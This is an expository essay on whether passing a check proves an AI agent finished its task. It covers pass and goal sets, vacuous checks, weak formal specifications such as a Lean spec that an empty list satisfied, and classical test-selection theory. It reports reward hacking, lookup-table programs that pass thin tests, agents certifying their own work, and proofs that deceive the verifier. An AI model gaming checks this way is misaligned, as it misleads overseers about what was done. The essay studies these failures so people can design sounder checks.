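# When Passing a Check Guarantees That an AI Agent Has Done the Task

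## What it means for a check to guarantee a goal

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files, run commands and write code for many steps without a person approving each one. Anyone who gives an agent a task needs a *completion criterion*, a rule for when the task counts as done. The rule usually depends on a *check*, a procedure that someone can run and that returns pass or fail, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a script that looks for a finished file. The *goal* is the set of outcomes that the person who set the task would accept as success. People can't run the goal itself, so they run the check and take a pass as a sign of success.

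Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a /goal command that lets the user set a completion condition. After each turn, a model checks whether the condition holds, and if it doesn't, the agent starts another turn. The documentation suggests using the command to migrate a module to a new programming interface "until every call site compiles and tests pass". But a migrated module can compile, pass its tests and still do the wrong thing. A user who sets such a condition and walks away is assuming, perhaps wrongly, that passing the check means the goal has been achieved.

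A very small task is enough to show when it holds. A user asks an agent for a Python function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the same numbers in increasing order, with duplicates removed. The user will accept the function if it passes three unit tests, each of which runs it on one input and compares the result with the right answer:

- [3, 1, 2] must give [1, 2, 3]
- [2, 2, 1] must give [1, 2]
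- [] must give []

### Pass set and goal set

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind on the work that achievements take, frames the question in terms of two sets. The pass set *P* contains every output that passes the check, and the goal set *G* contains every output that meets the goal. In the example, *P* contains every program that gets the three test inputs right, and *G* contains every program that gets all lists right. A check is *sound* if *P* lies inside *G*, so that every output that passes meets the goal. It is *complete* if *G* lies inside *P*, so that every output that meets the goal passes. An output in *P* but outside *G* is a *false pass*, and an output in *G* but outside *P* is a *false fail*.

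The three unit tests are complete, since a program that handles every list also handles these three, but they are not sound. Sunehag shows this with a lookup program, which here would return [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2], [1, 2] for [2, 2, 1], and [] for anything else. It passes all three tests but turns [5, 4] into an empty list. A programmer might also make an honest mistake that the tests miss, such as deleting neighbouring duplicates before sorting. That function passes because the two 2s in the second input are adjacent, but it turns [1, 2, 1] into [1, 1, 2]. A fourth test on [1, 2, 1] would expose this mistake, but a lookup program can pass any added test with one more line. No finite list of tests is therefore sound for this goal unless the user can assume something about the program.

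Either property is easy to get by itself, since a check that passes everything is complete and a check that fails everything is sound. Designers who tighten a check to remove false passes often create false fails. If the user adds a test that the function must call Python's built-in sorting routine exactly once, a correct function with a hand-written merge sort fails. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which language models write checks for agent tasks, has instructions that allow a check to assert only behaviour the task description requires, and never internal call counts or wording that the task does not prescribe. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) describes a similar problem in numerical work, where a test that requires exactly 1⅓ rejects 1.3334, although that is accurate enough for the application.

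*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for both faults before any agent starts work. One language model writes down the conditions that finished work must satisfy, and another attacks the list by describing situations in which the conditions give the wrong result. The conditions are "insufficient" if wrong work can satisfy all of them, as the lookup table does with the three unit tests. A condition is "over-strict" if correct work can fail it, as the merge sort fails the call count. If an attack still succeeds after a fixed number of repair rounds, the system withholds its verdict. Finding no attack proves little, because the attacking model can miss some.

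The terms differ between fields and are sometimes reversed. Staats and colleagues call the verdict on a single test "sound" if a pass means the program behaved correctly on that input. All three unit tests above are sound in that sense, but the suite is still unsound for the goal. In conformance testing, which compares a system with a formal model of it, lecture slides from the NATO Summer School, Marktoberdorf (2010), call a suite "sound" when every conforming system passes, which is Sunehag's completeness. They call a suite "exhaustive" when a pass implies conformance. A vendor who advertises a sound test suite may therefore be promising only that it will not reject good work.

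### Pass rates and goal rates

The same agent may write a good function in one run and a bad one in the next, so users mostly see rates. Sunehag fixes the system, its input and a limit on its work, and then compares how often the output passes with how often it meets the goal:

pass rate − goal rate = false-pass rate − false-fail rate

All four rates in the equation are shares of all runs. Runs that both pass and meet the goal count once in each rate on the left, so they cancel, leaving the share of runs that only pass minus the share that only meet the goal. A sound check has no false passes, so the true success rate is at least the pass rate. If the check is complete, the true success rate is at most the pass rate. For example, the three unit tests are a complete check, so if 90% of an agent's sorting functions pass them, at most 90% are correct.

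In Sunehag's example, an expression returns *a* where it should return the larger of *a* and *b*. Both can only be 0 or 1, so there are four possible input pairs. A generator proposes a valid repair half the time and otherwise proposes *a* again. A controller draws two proposals and returns the first one that passes its tests. If it tests all four pairs, it returns a valid repair with probability 3/4. If it tests only (0, 0) and (1, 1), every proposal passes, so it always returns the first draw and is right half the time. Under the weaker check, the pass rate rises from 75% to 100%, but the goal rate falls from 75% to 50%. The second draw no longer helps, because retries improve the result only when the check distinguishes between attempts.

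The identity gives only the difference between the false-pass and false-fail rates. If 10% of all runs are false passes and another 10% are false fails, the pass rate exactly equals the true success rate, even though one run in ten delivers bad work that the check passed.

These rates also apply only to one agent in one setting. Researchers on interactive proofs, in which a verifier tests a claimed proof with random challenges, require a stronger guarantee. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) defines *soundness error* as the probability of accepting a false claim even when the prover picks its strategy adversarially, and *completeness error* as the probability of rejecting an honest proof of a true claim. For six families of tasks, the paper bounds the soundness error below 2⁻²³, roughly one in eight million. A false-pass rate measured on a cooperative agent's output doesn't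 give this protection, because another agent, or the same one after training against the check, may produce mostly outputs that wrongly pass.

### The cheapest way to pass

Sunehag also asks what happens to an agent that economises. Work here means every step that the system executes to produce its output, including drafts and internal checks. Write w(*P*) for the least work with which the agent can produce any passing output, and w(*P* ∩ *G*) for the least work with which it can produce an output that passes and also meets the goal. Provided that the agent can pass at all, every cheapest passing run misses the goal exactly when

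w(*P*) < w(*P* ∩ *G*)

Passing a check and doing the task correctly may take more effort than passing alone. If it does, none of the passing runs that take the least effort are correct. If both take the same minimum effort, at least one of those runs is correct. For a sound check, the two minimums are always equal.

It can also be zero for an unsound check. In Python, the correct solution to the sorting task is a single expression, `sorted(set(xs))`, which is shorter than the lookup table, so an agent that spends as little effort as possible will most likely write the right function despite the thin tests. If the task is instead to draw up a hospital's staff rota, again with three worked examples as the tests, storing the three answers in a table is still easy, but writing a correct scheduler takes serious engineering. Three tests therefore leave a wide gap on the hard task, though they did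 no harm on the easy one. Hard tasks are also the ones people most want to hand over and find hardest to inspect.

Real agents do not always minimise work, so the result describes a pressure and does not predict any particular run. Sunehag connects the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. In AI, the familiar case is reward hacking, where an agent passes a check in a way the task setter did not intend. An agent that has stored the test inputs and their answers may also need less work to produce the lookup table.

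If no permitted input lets the agent pass a complete check within its budget, then the agent can't achieve the goal within that budget either. This doesn't follow if the check is sound but not complete, because passing it may be much harder than achieving the goal. For example, if the user demands a machine-checked proof along with the sorting function, an agent could write a perfect function and still fail the check because it didn't produce the proof.

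### Guarantees with conditions attached

Sometimes a check can cover every case, and a pass then guarantees the goal without any assumptions about how the program was produced. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, studies an agent that repairs small programs with up to eight yes-or-no inputs. The checker tests every row of the truth table, 256 rows for eight inputs, and accepts only a program that gets them all right. Each further input doubles the number of rows. Checking every case is infeasible for the sorting function, because there are more than 10⁹⁶ lists of ten 32-bit numbers alone.

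So most real guarantees are conditional. One kind of condition restricts which programs the agent could have submitted. Suppose the submission belongs to a class of programs *C*. The check is sound for *C* if every program in *C* that passes also meets the goal. If the user knew that the agent had submitted either sorted(set(xs)) or the function that deletes neighbouring duplicates first, the extra test on [1, 2, 1] would settle whether the submission was correct. Testing theory has more useful classes, such as the implementations with no more than a stated number of internal states. The suites that van den Bos, Janssen and Moerman (2018) construct detect every faulty implementation in that class, provided that test execution is fair. The testers have to justify the bound on states separately, because an implementation that exceeds it may pass the suite and still be faulty.

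Other conditions concern the circumstances in which the program runs. *FCP* (2026), a protocol for verifying artifacts that language models generate, uses an assume-guarantee definition, under which the required property must hold for as long as the assumptions have held without interruption. Once an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies. For the sorting function, the assumption is that the input is a list of whole numbers. If the user's real data contain missing values, even a flawless proof doesn't apply to them.

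A check is sound if, whenever the record of the work is admissible and the checker accepts, the answer is correct. Lu treats soundness as a condition that someone has to justify, separate from whether the checker is consistent. Majority voting over *N* independent runs of the same check pushes the random error below e^(−N/18), but it cannot correct a checker that systematically accepts a wrong answer. The same limit applies to any completion condition that a language model judges. The model could return the same wrong verdict a hundred times, and Lu notes that repeated calls to a model judge may not even be independent.

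### From a recorded pass to the goal

A user who reads "passed" in a log and concludes that the task is done relies on four claims: the specification matches the goal, passing the check establishes that the work meets the specification, the check actually ran on the delivered work, and the result still holds at the end. Stronger support for one claim does not make up for a gap in another.

A specification is a precise written statement meant to capture the goal. Suppose the user writes that "the output must be in strictly increasing order". A function that always returns the empty list satisfies this, and a program verifier could prove that it does so for every possible input. The verifier works from the specification alone, so it cannot detect that the specification does not require the output to contain the same items as the input. *claimcheck* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing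 formal specifications with the plain-language requirements behind them, warns of the same omission. Whether a function achieves the goal can also depend on facts about the world. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) adopts Zave and Jackson's 1997 argument that a specification satisfies the requirements only together with domain knowledge. If the list contains customer numbers and the user wants each customer once, even a correct function achieves this only if no customer has two numbers.

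Whether passing the check guarantees that the specification is met is again a question of soundness, this time relative to the specification rather than the goal. Agents add a further problem because they may choose the check themselves. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed tasks from one pairing of a model with its surrounding software. The agent could not see the official acceptance criterion and had to construct its own, and the study reports 35 cases in which it certified its own work. Sun and colleagues try to prevent this by deriving the final requirements only from the task text and information about the starting state. The component that writes the requirements cannot see the agent's work or the agent's account of it, so the agent cannot reduce the goal to "the provided tests pass".

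The check must also have run, and on the right thing. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove that their system never marks a step as done without a recorded verdict from a separate checker. They note that this establishes only that a verdict exists, and that the verdict may still be undeserved. A *vacuous check* passes because the thing it should examine is missing or never examined. For example, a script that runs every test in a folder and reports failures will report none if the folder is empty. In an example from the paper, a check for invented legal citations built its search pattern from the list of genuine ones, so it never examined a made-up case in an unknown law reporter. They found 47 vacuous checks in their own catalogue, in code that had already shipped and passed review. They distinguish vacuous checks from self-attestation, where the work is present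 and the criterion is strict but the agent supplied the value under test, as when a unit test takes its expected answer from a file that the agent wrote.

An agent's log is weak evidence of what it delivered, for similar reasons. Sun and colleagues don't pass an attempt on evidence from the log alone, and inspect the delivered files and programs instead. They tested this on 36 tasks, where the aim was to pick a good attempt from a mix of good and bad ones. Their system succeeded on 30, and a method that scored the logs with the same underlying model succeeded on 24. The comparison somewhat favors their system, because they counted a tie for first place as a success if any of the tied attempts was good. The two systems also differ in ways other than access to the files.

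Even a deserved pass can become outdated if the agent later changes its work. If the agent tidies up its sorting function after the tests have passed, the pass applies to the earlier version. On a long task, a later step can also undo an earlier one whose check has already passed. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), which builds multi-stage tasks for agents at a computer terminal, addresses this by having the last stage's checks re-examine the results of all earlier stages. It also requires each stage's check to fail on the state before that stage begins, which rules out checks that would pass with no work done. Repeating the checks at the end covers the state at handover. If the user needs a server to keep running through the following week, that is a further goal and needs a guarantee covering that week.

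## Writing down the real goal

Even a flawless verifier accepts a wrong program if the specification allows it, as with the function that always returns an empty list. This has also happened in a published benchmark.

### The empty list that passed

In *vericoding*, a language model receives a formal specification and has to write a program together with a machine-checkable proof that the program meets it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, assembled 12,504 specifications for this purpose. One of them, which came from an earlier benchmark called CLEVER, concerns the running example of sorting a list and removing duplicates. Its language is Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. For an input list *l*, it has two clauses:

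- for every number x, x is in the result if and only if (x is in *l* and x occurs exactly once in the result)
- the result is in increasing order, with equal neighbours allowed

A model submitted a program that returns the empty list for every input. Lean correctly accepted the proof because the program meets this specification.

The first clause is at fault because the empty list satisfies it whatever *l* contains. An "if and only if" statement is true when both sides are false. No number is in the empty list, so the left side is false for every x. Every number occurs zero times in it, not once, so the right side is false too. The empty list is also trivially in order.

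The clause also allows many wrong results besides the empty list. If a result leaves out a number, both sides of the clause are false for that number, so omissions never break it. A result breaks the clause only if it repeats a number or includes one that isn't in *l*. For the input [3, 1, 2], the specification accepts eight outputs, including [], [1, 3] and [1, 2, 3]. For a list with *k* different numbers, it accepts 2ᵏ outputs, only one of which is right. The task file included a worked example with the expected answer [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123], but it was in a comment, which Lean ignores.

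Moving the brackets doesn't repair the clause. If it read "(x is in the result if and only if x is in *l*) and x occurs exactly once in the result", for every number x, then every whole number would have to appear in the result, and no finite list could pass. The "exactly once" condition should apply only to numbers that are in the result:

1. for every number x, x is in the result if and only if x is in *l*
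2. every number in the result occurs there exactly once
3. the result is in increasing order

Under these clauses, each input has exactly one correct output. At least one exists, because the distinct numbers in *l*, written in increasing order, satisfy all three clauses. Any two lists that satisfy them contain the same numbers by clause 1 and have no repeats by clause 2, so they can differ only in order. Clause 3 puts both in increasing order, so they are the same list.

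Bursuc and colleagues also read five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and data source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. One weak specification in the collection describes convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers into a third. It specifies only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of that length meets it. The 9% figure may overstate how common weak specifications are, because the sample includes only tasks that a model solved, and weak specifications are easier to meet. GPT-5 solved 38% of a separate group of Lean tasks with weaker specifications, compared with 18% of the other Lean tasks, although the two groups also differ in other ways.

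### Too weak and too strong

A specification that is too weak produces false passes, and one that is too strong produces false fails. With programs it is easy to mix these up, because a specification usually has two parts. The *precondition* states which inputs the program has to handle, and the *postcondition* states which outputs are right for a given input. A proof about a program *p* then establishes that

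for every input x, if Pre(x) then Post(x, p(x))

A proof that a program meets its specification covers only inputs that satisfy the precondition. It guarantees the goal if every input the user cares about satisfies the precondition and the postcondition allows only right outputs for those inputs. Making the precondition too strict therefore weakens the specification, because the program may do anything on the inputs that the precondition rules out.

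*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the possible faults with a search task. Given a sorted list and a number *k*, the program must return the first position of *k*, counting from 0, or −1 if *k* is absent.

| Fault in the specification | Example that exposes it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition requires strictly increasing numbers | It excludes [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], a valid input | False pass: a program that mishandles repeated numbers can still have a proof |
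| Precondition checks only the list's length | It admits [3, 2, 3], which is not sorted | False fail: a correct search that relies on sorting has no proof |
| Postcondition never allows −1 | 24 is absent from [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | False fail: no program can return an acceptable answer |
| Postcondition allows any position of *k* | It accepts position 3 for 20, which first occurs at position 1 | False pass |

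Agarwal and colleagues call a precondition complete if it accepts every valid input. An incomplete precondition, as in the first row, therefore leads to false passes, whereas an incomplete check leads to false fails.

### How often models write faithful specifications

Writing specifications by hand is slow, so people increasingly ask models to do it. Agarwal and colleagues measured how well this works on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. An agent received each problem in plain language and wrote a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Verus normally uses these conditions without running them, so the researchers extended a tool that turns them into ordinary code and ran that code on concrete examples.

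Each specification had to accept valid inputs and right answers, and reject invalid inputs and wrong answers. Most of the examples that had to be rejected came from "hacks", which are inputs that contestants devise to break one another's solutions. The precondition had to reject hacks that the site had ruled invalid, and the postcondition had to reject the wrong answers that attacked programs had given to valid hacks. A specification counted as faithful only if it handled every example for its problem correctly, and problems had 234 examples on average.

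Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% instead of 57.8% if the test had used only examples that a specification should accept, so testing a specification only on correct answers will miss many faults.

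GPT-5.3-Codex could solve many of the problems for which it had written a wrong specification. When the researchers had it write Python programs for 187 of them, it solved 153. It also judged its own specifications unreliably, approving 49 of 191 that compiled but failed at least one example.

Another risk is that a model that sees the program while writing a specification may describe what the program does instead of what it should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,403 C programs by human contestants, 500 correct and 903 incorrect. Three models received the problem statement and a program, with no hint about whether it was correct, and wrote a specification for the verifier Frama-C.

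A faithful specification should make verification fail for a wrong program, but verification can also fail because the specification is wrong. The researchers ran each program on up to 40 contest tests, using its specification as a monitor that stopped any run that broke a condition. They counted a specification as faithful if verification failed and the monitor stopped more than 40% of the runs with wrong answers. Even with this lenient threshold, only 24% to 26% of the wrong programs received a faithful specification, depending on the model.

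Between 4% and 9% of the wrong programs passed verification. Across the three models, there were 185 of these false passes. In 111 of them the specification repeated the program's mistake, and in the other 74 it was too weak. These counts are approximate, because the method could not classify many specifications, including 303 of the 727 that GPT-5.5 wrote in valid syntax.

The results on correct programs show that a specification can pass verification by copying the code. One problem defines a growing diamond of cells step by step and asks for the number of cells, which the program computes as 2n(n−1)+1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it specified that the result equals 2n(n−1)+1, and Frama-C proved this immediately. The proof establishes only that the program computes the formula written in it. When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it specified the step-by-step definition, which is closer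 to the goal, but Frama-C could not finish the proof. Across all correct programs, the models' specifications passed verification 22.7% of the time when the models saw only the code and 18.5% when they also saw the requirement. A user who chooses the method with the most successful proofs may therefore get the weakest check.

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the copying by having the models first work out the conditions from the requirement alone and then repair the full specification using feedback from the verifier. The share of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29%. But for GPT-5.5, the repair rounds lowered the number of faithful specifications from 256 to 251. A failed proof may mean that the specification needs repair or that the program is wrong, and a model that always changes the specification to make the proof succeed can end up with one that describes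 the bug.

The figures from these two studies are not directly comparable. Agarwal and colleagues gave their agents tools, examples and up to 75 minutes per problem, and did not include a program that could mislead them. In the main test by Wang and colleagues, each model answered once, with its extended reasoning switched off.

Success rates can also be too high if nobody checks how the proofs succeeded. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models annotate C programs so that a verifier could prove a stated property. Measured accuracy fell by about 20% once they excluded answers that deceived the prover or ignored constraints in the surrounding code.

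### Passing vacuously

A statement holds *vacuously* if it is true for a reason unrelated to what it should establish. The idea comes from model checking, where a tool explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a property holds in all of them. A typical property is that every request eventually gets a reply. This also holds in a system where no request ever occurs, and an engineer who sees the pass may conclude that the replies work. In 1997 Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh defined the problem generally. A property passes vacuously if any other condition could replace some part of it and the property would still pass. In a system without requests, "gets a reply" is such a part.

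By this definition, the empty-list program passed vacuously. Its result is empty, so "x occurs exactly once in the result" is false, which makes the right side of the faulty clause false whatever the input list contains. The program would still pass if "x is in *l*" were replaced with any other condition.

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) automated a vacuity test for mathematics that AI agents had translated into Lean. Their program replaces the conclusion of a proved theorem with an opaque symbol and recompiles the proof. Since the symbol has no properties that Lean can use, a proof that depends on the conclusion should now fail. If it still compiles, the most likely explanation is that the theorem's assumptions contradict one another, because anything follows from a contradiction.

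A theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics, prompted the test. The zeros are complex numbers, each with a real and an imaginary part, and the source lists those in one quadrant of the plane by increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed that the list contained every zero in the quadrant and that the real parts increased along it. No list can satisfy both assumptions. The quadrant contains zeros whose real parts are arbitrarily close to 0, so some zero always has a smaller real part than the first one on the list. Only the vacuity test caught this error. The proof still compiled, and every language-model judge in the comparison rated the translation faithful.

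The opaque-symbol test can raise false alarms and miss cases. Mei and Douglas ran it on three outside datasets, together with a simpler check for proofs that trivial methods can complete. Of the 39 statements the two checks flagged, 13 were already labelled wrong in the datasets, expert review confirmed defects in 5 more, and 21 were false alarms. Only the simpler check could run on two of the datasets, because the opaque-symbol test needs a finished proof. The opaque-symbol test would miss the empty-list program, because its proof uses the exact form of the conclusion.

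Contradictory assumptions are just as dangerous in a program's specification. If no input can satisfy the precondition, every program meets the specification, including one that does nothing.

### Testing a specification before relying on it

Someone who has written a specification can try it on examples before any agent works towards it. Take the input [2, 1, 2] for the sorting task:

1. **Known good outputs.** The specification must accept [1, 2]. If it doesn't, some clause is too strong.
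2. **Known bad outputs.** Each should be wrong in a different way. [2, 1] is in the wrong order, [1, 2, 2] repeats a number, [1, 2, 3] adds one and [1] loses one. The faulty Lean specification rejects the first three but accepts [1], so a tester who forgot about lost numbers would have approved it.
3. **Do-nothing outputs.** The specification must reject the empty list and the unchanged input. The faulty one accepts the empty list.
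4. **Uniqueness.** There are 85 lists of at most three numbers between 0 and 3. The faulty specification accepts four of them, namely [], [1], [2] and [1, 2], while the corrected one accepts only [1, 2].

The do-nothing step also works for test suites. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) builds training tasks in which agents recreate an existing program from its observable behaviour. Other agents write the tests, and the system flags any test that a dummy program passes. It also flags tests that the original program fails, since these are too strong or wrong. The test-writing agents repair the flagged tests, and the final suite keeps only tests that pass every check.

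If a specification accepts only one output for an input, and it accepts the right output, then no wrong output can pass for that input. Uniqueness alone is not enough, because the specification "the result is empty" accepts exactly one output for every input, and that output is almost always wrong. A proof of uniqueness like the one above covers all inputs at once, and a proof checker can verify it. Many goals allow several right answers, though. A hospital can staff the same week in many acceptable ways, so a specification that accepted only one rota would be too strong. For such goals, the tester can look at pairs of different outputs that the specification accepts and ask whether the user would be content with either.

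The tester should find at least one real input that satisfies the precondition, which shows that its assumptions don't contradict each other. Trying a few ordinary inputs and a few extreme ones, such as an empty list or a list with many repeated items, helps show whether the precondition excludes inputs it should allow.

Useful examples of wrong answers are hard to invent. Agarwal and colleagues relied on contest hacks partly because language models struggle to find inputs that break a nearly correct program. People without such a collection can use old bug reports or wrong answers that earlier versions of the software gave.

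If the plain-language description is wrong, a faithful translation repeats the mistake. Mei and Douglas looked for such mistakes by calculating both sides of a formula at sample points. In one set of graduate-level problems, 41 statements that the dataset labelled correct failed this numerical check, and expert review found a real defect in all 41, mostly in the original text. Their full method combines the numerical and vacuity checks with language-model judges. Depending on the dataset, between 1.9% and 9.2% of the statements it accepted were labelled incorrect. When GPT-5.5 judged alone, the figure was 4.4% to 14.8%, or 15.7% on their own dataset. However, the full method produced more false fails, flagging between 15% and 45% of the correct statements.

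### When nothing observed settles the goal

All of these tests assume that somebody knows which outputs are right. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts a list and removes the duplicates, but gives no examples. The user may want to keep one copy of every number, so that [2, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2], or to drop every number that occurs more than once, so that the same list becomes [1]. Both readings fit the request, and no function can satisfy both.

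Lu proves that in such a situation, a check that is sound under both readings must reject everything. The same check runs whether the user's goal set is *G*₁ or *G*₂, because nothing in the request or the system's construction depends on which goal the user has. If the check is sound for both goals, everything it accepts lies in both *G*₁ and *G*₂. The two sets have no outputs in common, so the check accepts nothing.

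In Lu's example, a person privately chooses 0 or 1, and the right output is the number they chose. An agent that guesses may be right half the time, but a check that accepts its guess is unsound for one of the two possible choices. More computing power or a better proof checker doesn't help, because the agent lacks a fact about the person and has to obtain it or abstain.

The result requires a check to be sound for both goals, but a user may accept a check that is sound for only one of them. An agent that picks the more likely goal will often be right, but the user bears the risk that it guessed wrong, and no proof about the program reduces that risk. The result also doesn't apply if some output meets both goals. For example, if the user's lists never contain repeats, a function that only sorts them meets both goals, so a check can safely accept it.

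The agent needs to ask the person about the goal only if no other permitted source, such as existing code or project documentation, reveals it, so Lu's argument also doesn't mean that a person must supervise the agent throughout. One answer can be enough: if the agent asks what [2, 1, 2] should give and the user replies [1, 2], this rules out the second reading, and the agent can add the pair to the specification's known good outputs.

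## Choosing finite tests that prove correctness

A faithful specification lets a tester judge any single output, but most programs accept far more inputs than anyone can try. For some kinds of program, a small set of tests can still prove that every output is right, but only if the tester already knows something about the program that they couldn't learn from the tests.

### When a successful test is a proof

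Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate that a program has no errors. Their theorem concerns the rule by which a tester chooses tests, which they call a test criterion. "Use one list that contains a repeated number" is a criterion, and many different tests satisfy it. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, writes out the two properties that the theorem requires:

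- A criterion is *reliable* for a program if the program either passes every test set that satisfies the criterion or fails every one.
- A criterion is *valid* for a program if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, it fails at least one test set that satisfies the criterion.

Suppose a criterion is both reliable and valid, and the program passes one test set that satisfies it. If the program were wrong on some input, then by validity it would fail another such test set. But reliability means that the program can't pass one and fail another, so it must be right on every input.

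The faulty sorting function that deletes neighbouring duplicates before sorting shows how either property can be missing. For this function, "use one list that contains a repeated number" is valid, because [2, 2, 1] satisfies it and exposes the mistake. It isn't reliable, because [1, 2, 1] also satisfies it and the function passes. "Use one list without repeated numbers" is reliable, because the function passes every such test, but it isn't valid, because none of those tests exposes the mistake.

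Weyuker and Ostrand showed in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both, according to *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997). If a criterion isn't valid for a program, the program is wrong but passes every test set that satisfies the criterion, so the criterion is reliable. If the program is correct, every criterion is both reliable and valid.

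Once a program has passed, proving that the criterion is reliable and valid for that program amounts to proving that the program is correct. Testers therefore need another way to establish the two properties, usually for a whole class of programs at once. Bougé treats testing as a special kind of proof, in which a person must reason about the criterion and a computer can do the rest.

### No tool can find such tests for every program

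Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, calls a test set reliable if it exposes an error whenever the program has one, and proves that no computable strategy can choose a reliable set for every program. Every program does have a reliable set with at most one test, since a single failing input is enough if the program is wrong and the empty set is enough if it is right. The hard part is finding that set without already knowing whether the program is right.

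No tool can find finite tests that prove correctness for every program it is given. Suppose a tool could read any program and list finitely many inputs such that, if the program returns 0 on all of them, it returns 0 on every input. Take any program Q and write a second program P that, given a number n, runs Q for n steps and returns 1 if Q has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. P always finishes, and it returns 0 on every input exactly when Q never stops. Running P on the tool's inputs would reveal whether Q ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the tool can't exist.

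Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general. If some programs compute a function with a given property, such as sorting every list, and others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether its function has that property.

These results rule out a tool that works for all programs, but not one that works for a restricted class, such as programs that compute quadratic polynomials.

### Stating the assumption openly

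Gaudel and Le Gall (2008) write in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications* that all testing methods assume something about the program, because "a totally erratic system, or a diabolic one" may pass a test set and fail later. Even running every possible test once proves correctness only if the program is deterministic, with results that don't depend on hidden internal state.

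To get from an infinite set of tests to a finite one, the tester has to make further assumptions, which Gaudel and Le Gall call *selection hypotheses*. They describe two common kinds. With a *uniformity hypothesis*, the tester divides the tests into groups and assumes that a program passing one test in a group would pass them all. With a *regularity hypothesis*, the tester assumes that a program passing every test up to a certain size also passes all the larger ones.

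Their example is a container of numbers that may hold several copies of the same number, with a remove operation that should take out one copy. The specification has six rules, and the simplest strategy tests each rule once. The test for the rule about removing the most recently added number checks that removing 0 from [0, 1] leaves [1]. The uniformity hypothesis is that a program that passes this test handles every other case of the rule correctly. The hypothesis is false for an operation that removes every copy, which a programmer could easily write. That version passes all six tests, but it turns [0, 0] into an empty container when it should leave [0].

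Gaudel and Le Gall weaken such hypotheses by splitting each group according to the cases in the specification, which leads to tests with duplicates. They report that one or two rounds of splitting have usually been enough for what test engineers consider good coverage, though this practical experience proves nothing about a particular program. Regularity hypotheses need similar care. If a program stores its numbers in an array with 100 places, tests on containers of up to 100 numbers won't show what happens with 101. A tester who has written the hypothesis down at least knows to look for such limits in the code.

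Judging the output may need a hypothesis too. If the program provides no trustworthy way to compare two containers, the tester can only use them in further operations and compare the results. There are infinitely many ways to do this, and a program could fail in any one of them and no other.

The tester might also know a finite list of programs that the submission could be. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) gives the clearest result of this kind. It proves that if the submitted program and a correct one both belong to a known finite set, finitely many tests can determine whether they are equivalent. One input on which a candidate differs from the correct program is enough to eliminate that candidate. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling the list raises this bound only by a constant.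 The result would be of little use for an agent's unrestricted code.

### Classes in which a few tests are enough

Some infinite classes of programs need only a few tests. Suppose a program and its target both compute polynomials of degree at most *d* in one variable. If they agree at *d* + 1 different inputs, the program is correct. This is because the difference between the two polynomials also has degree at most *d*, and such a polynomial can be zero at *d* + 1 points only if it is zero everywhere.

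For the target x², tests at 0, 1 and 2 are enough to prove the program correct if it computes a polynomial of degree at most 2. They aren't enough if it might compute a cubic. For example, x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2) passes all three tests but gives 15 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9.

A *sorting network* is another example. It sorts *n* numbers with a fixed list of compare-and-swap operations, each of which looks at two fixed positions and puts the smaller number first. By the 0-1 principle, a network that sorts all 2ⁿ lists of 0s and 1s also sorts every list of *n* numbers. For ten numbers, this takes 1,024 tests, whereas ten different numbers can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders.

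To see why, suppose a network compares positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3. It turns [3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 3], which is wrong because 2 comes before 1. Replacing every number that is at least 2 with 1, and every smaller number with 0, changes the input to [1, 1, 0]. The network turns this into [1, 0, 1], which is also out of order and matches the old output after the same replacement. The outputs match because the replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so a compare-and-swap gives the same result whether the replacement happens before or after it. For any list that a network fails to sort, a threshold between two misplaced numbers therefore gives a list of 0s and 1s that it also fails to sort.

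The principle doesn't apply to ordinary sorting programs. A Python function that sorts lists of 0s and 1s but returns every other list unchanged would pass all 1,024 tests. The tester can confirm that the principle applies by checking that the submission is a fixed list of compare-and-swap operations.

A single test is enough for one class of LISP programs, which Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) consider in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. These programs only take nested pairs apart and join the pieces into new pairs. They can't branch, and they never split a pair just to rebuild it. If every item in the input has a different label, the output shows where each piece came from, so a program that turns (a, b) into (b, a) must swap the two halves of every pair. If two such programs return the same result on an input of this kind, they are equivalent.

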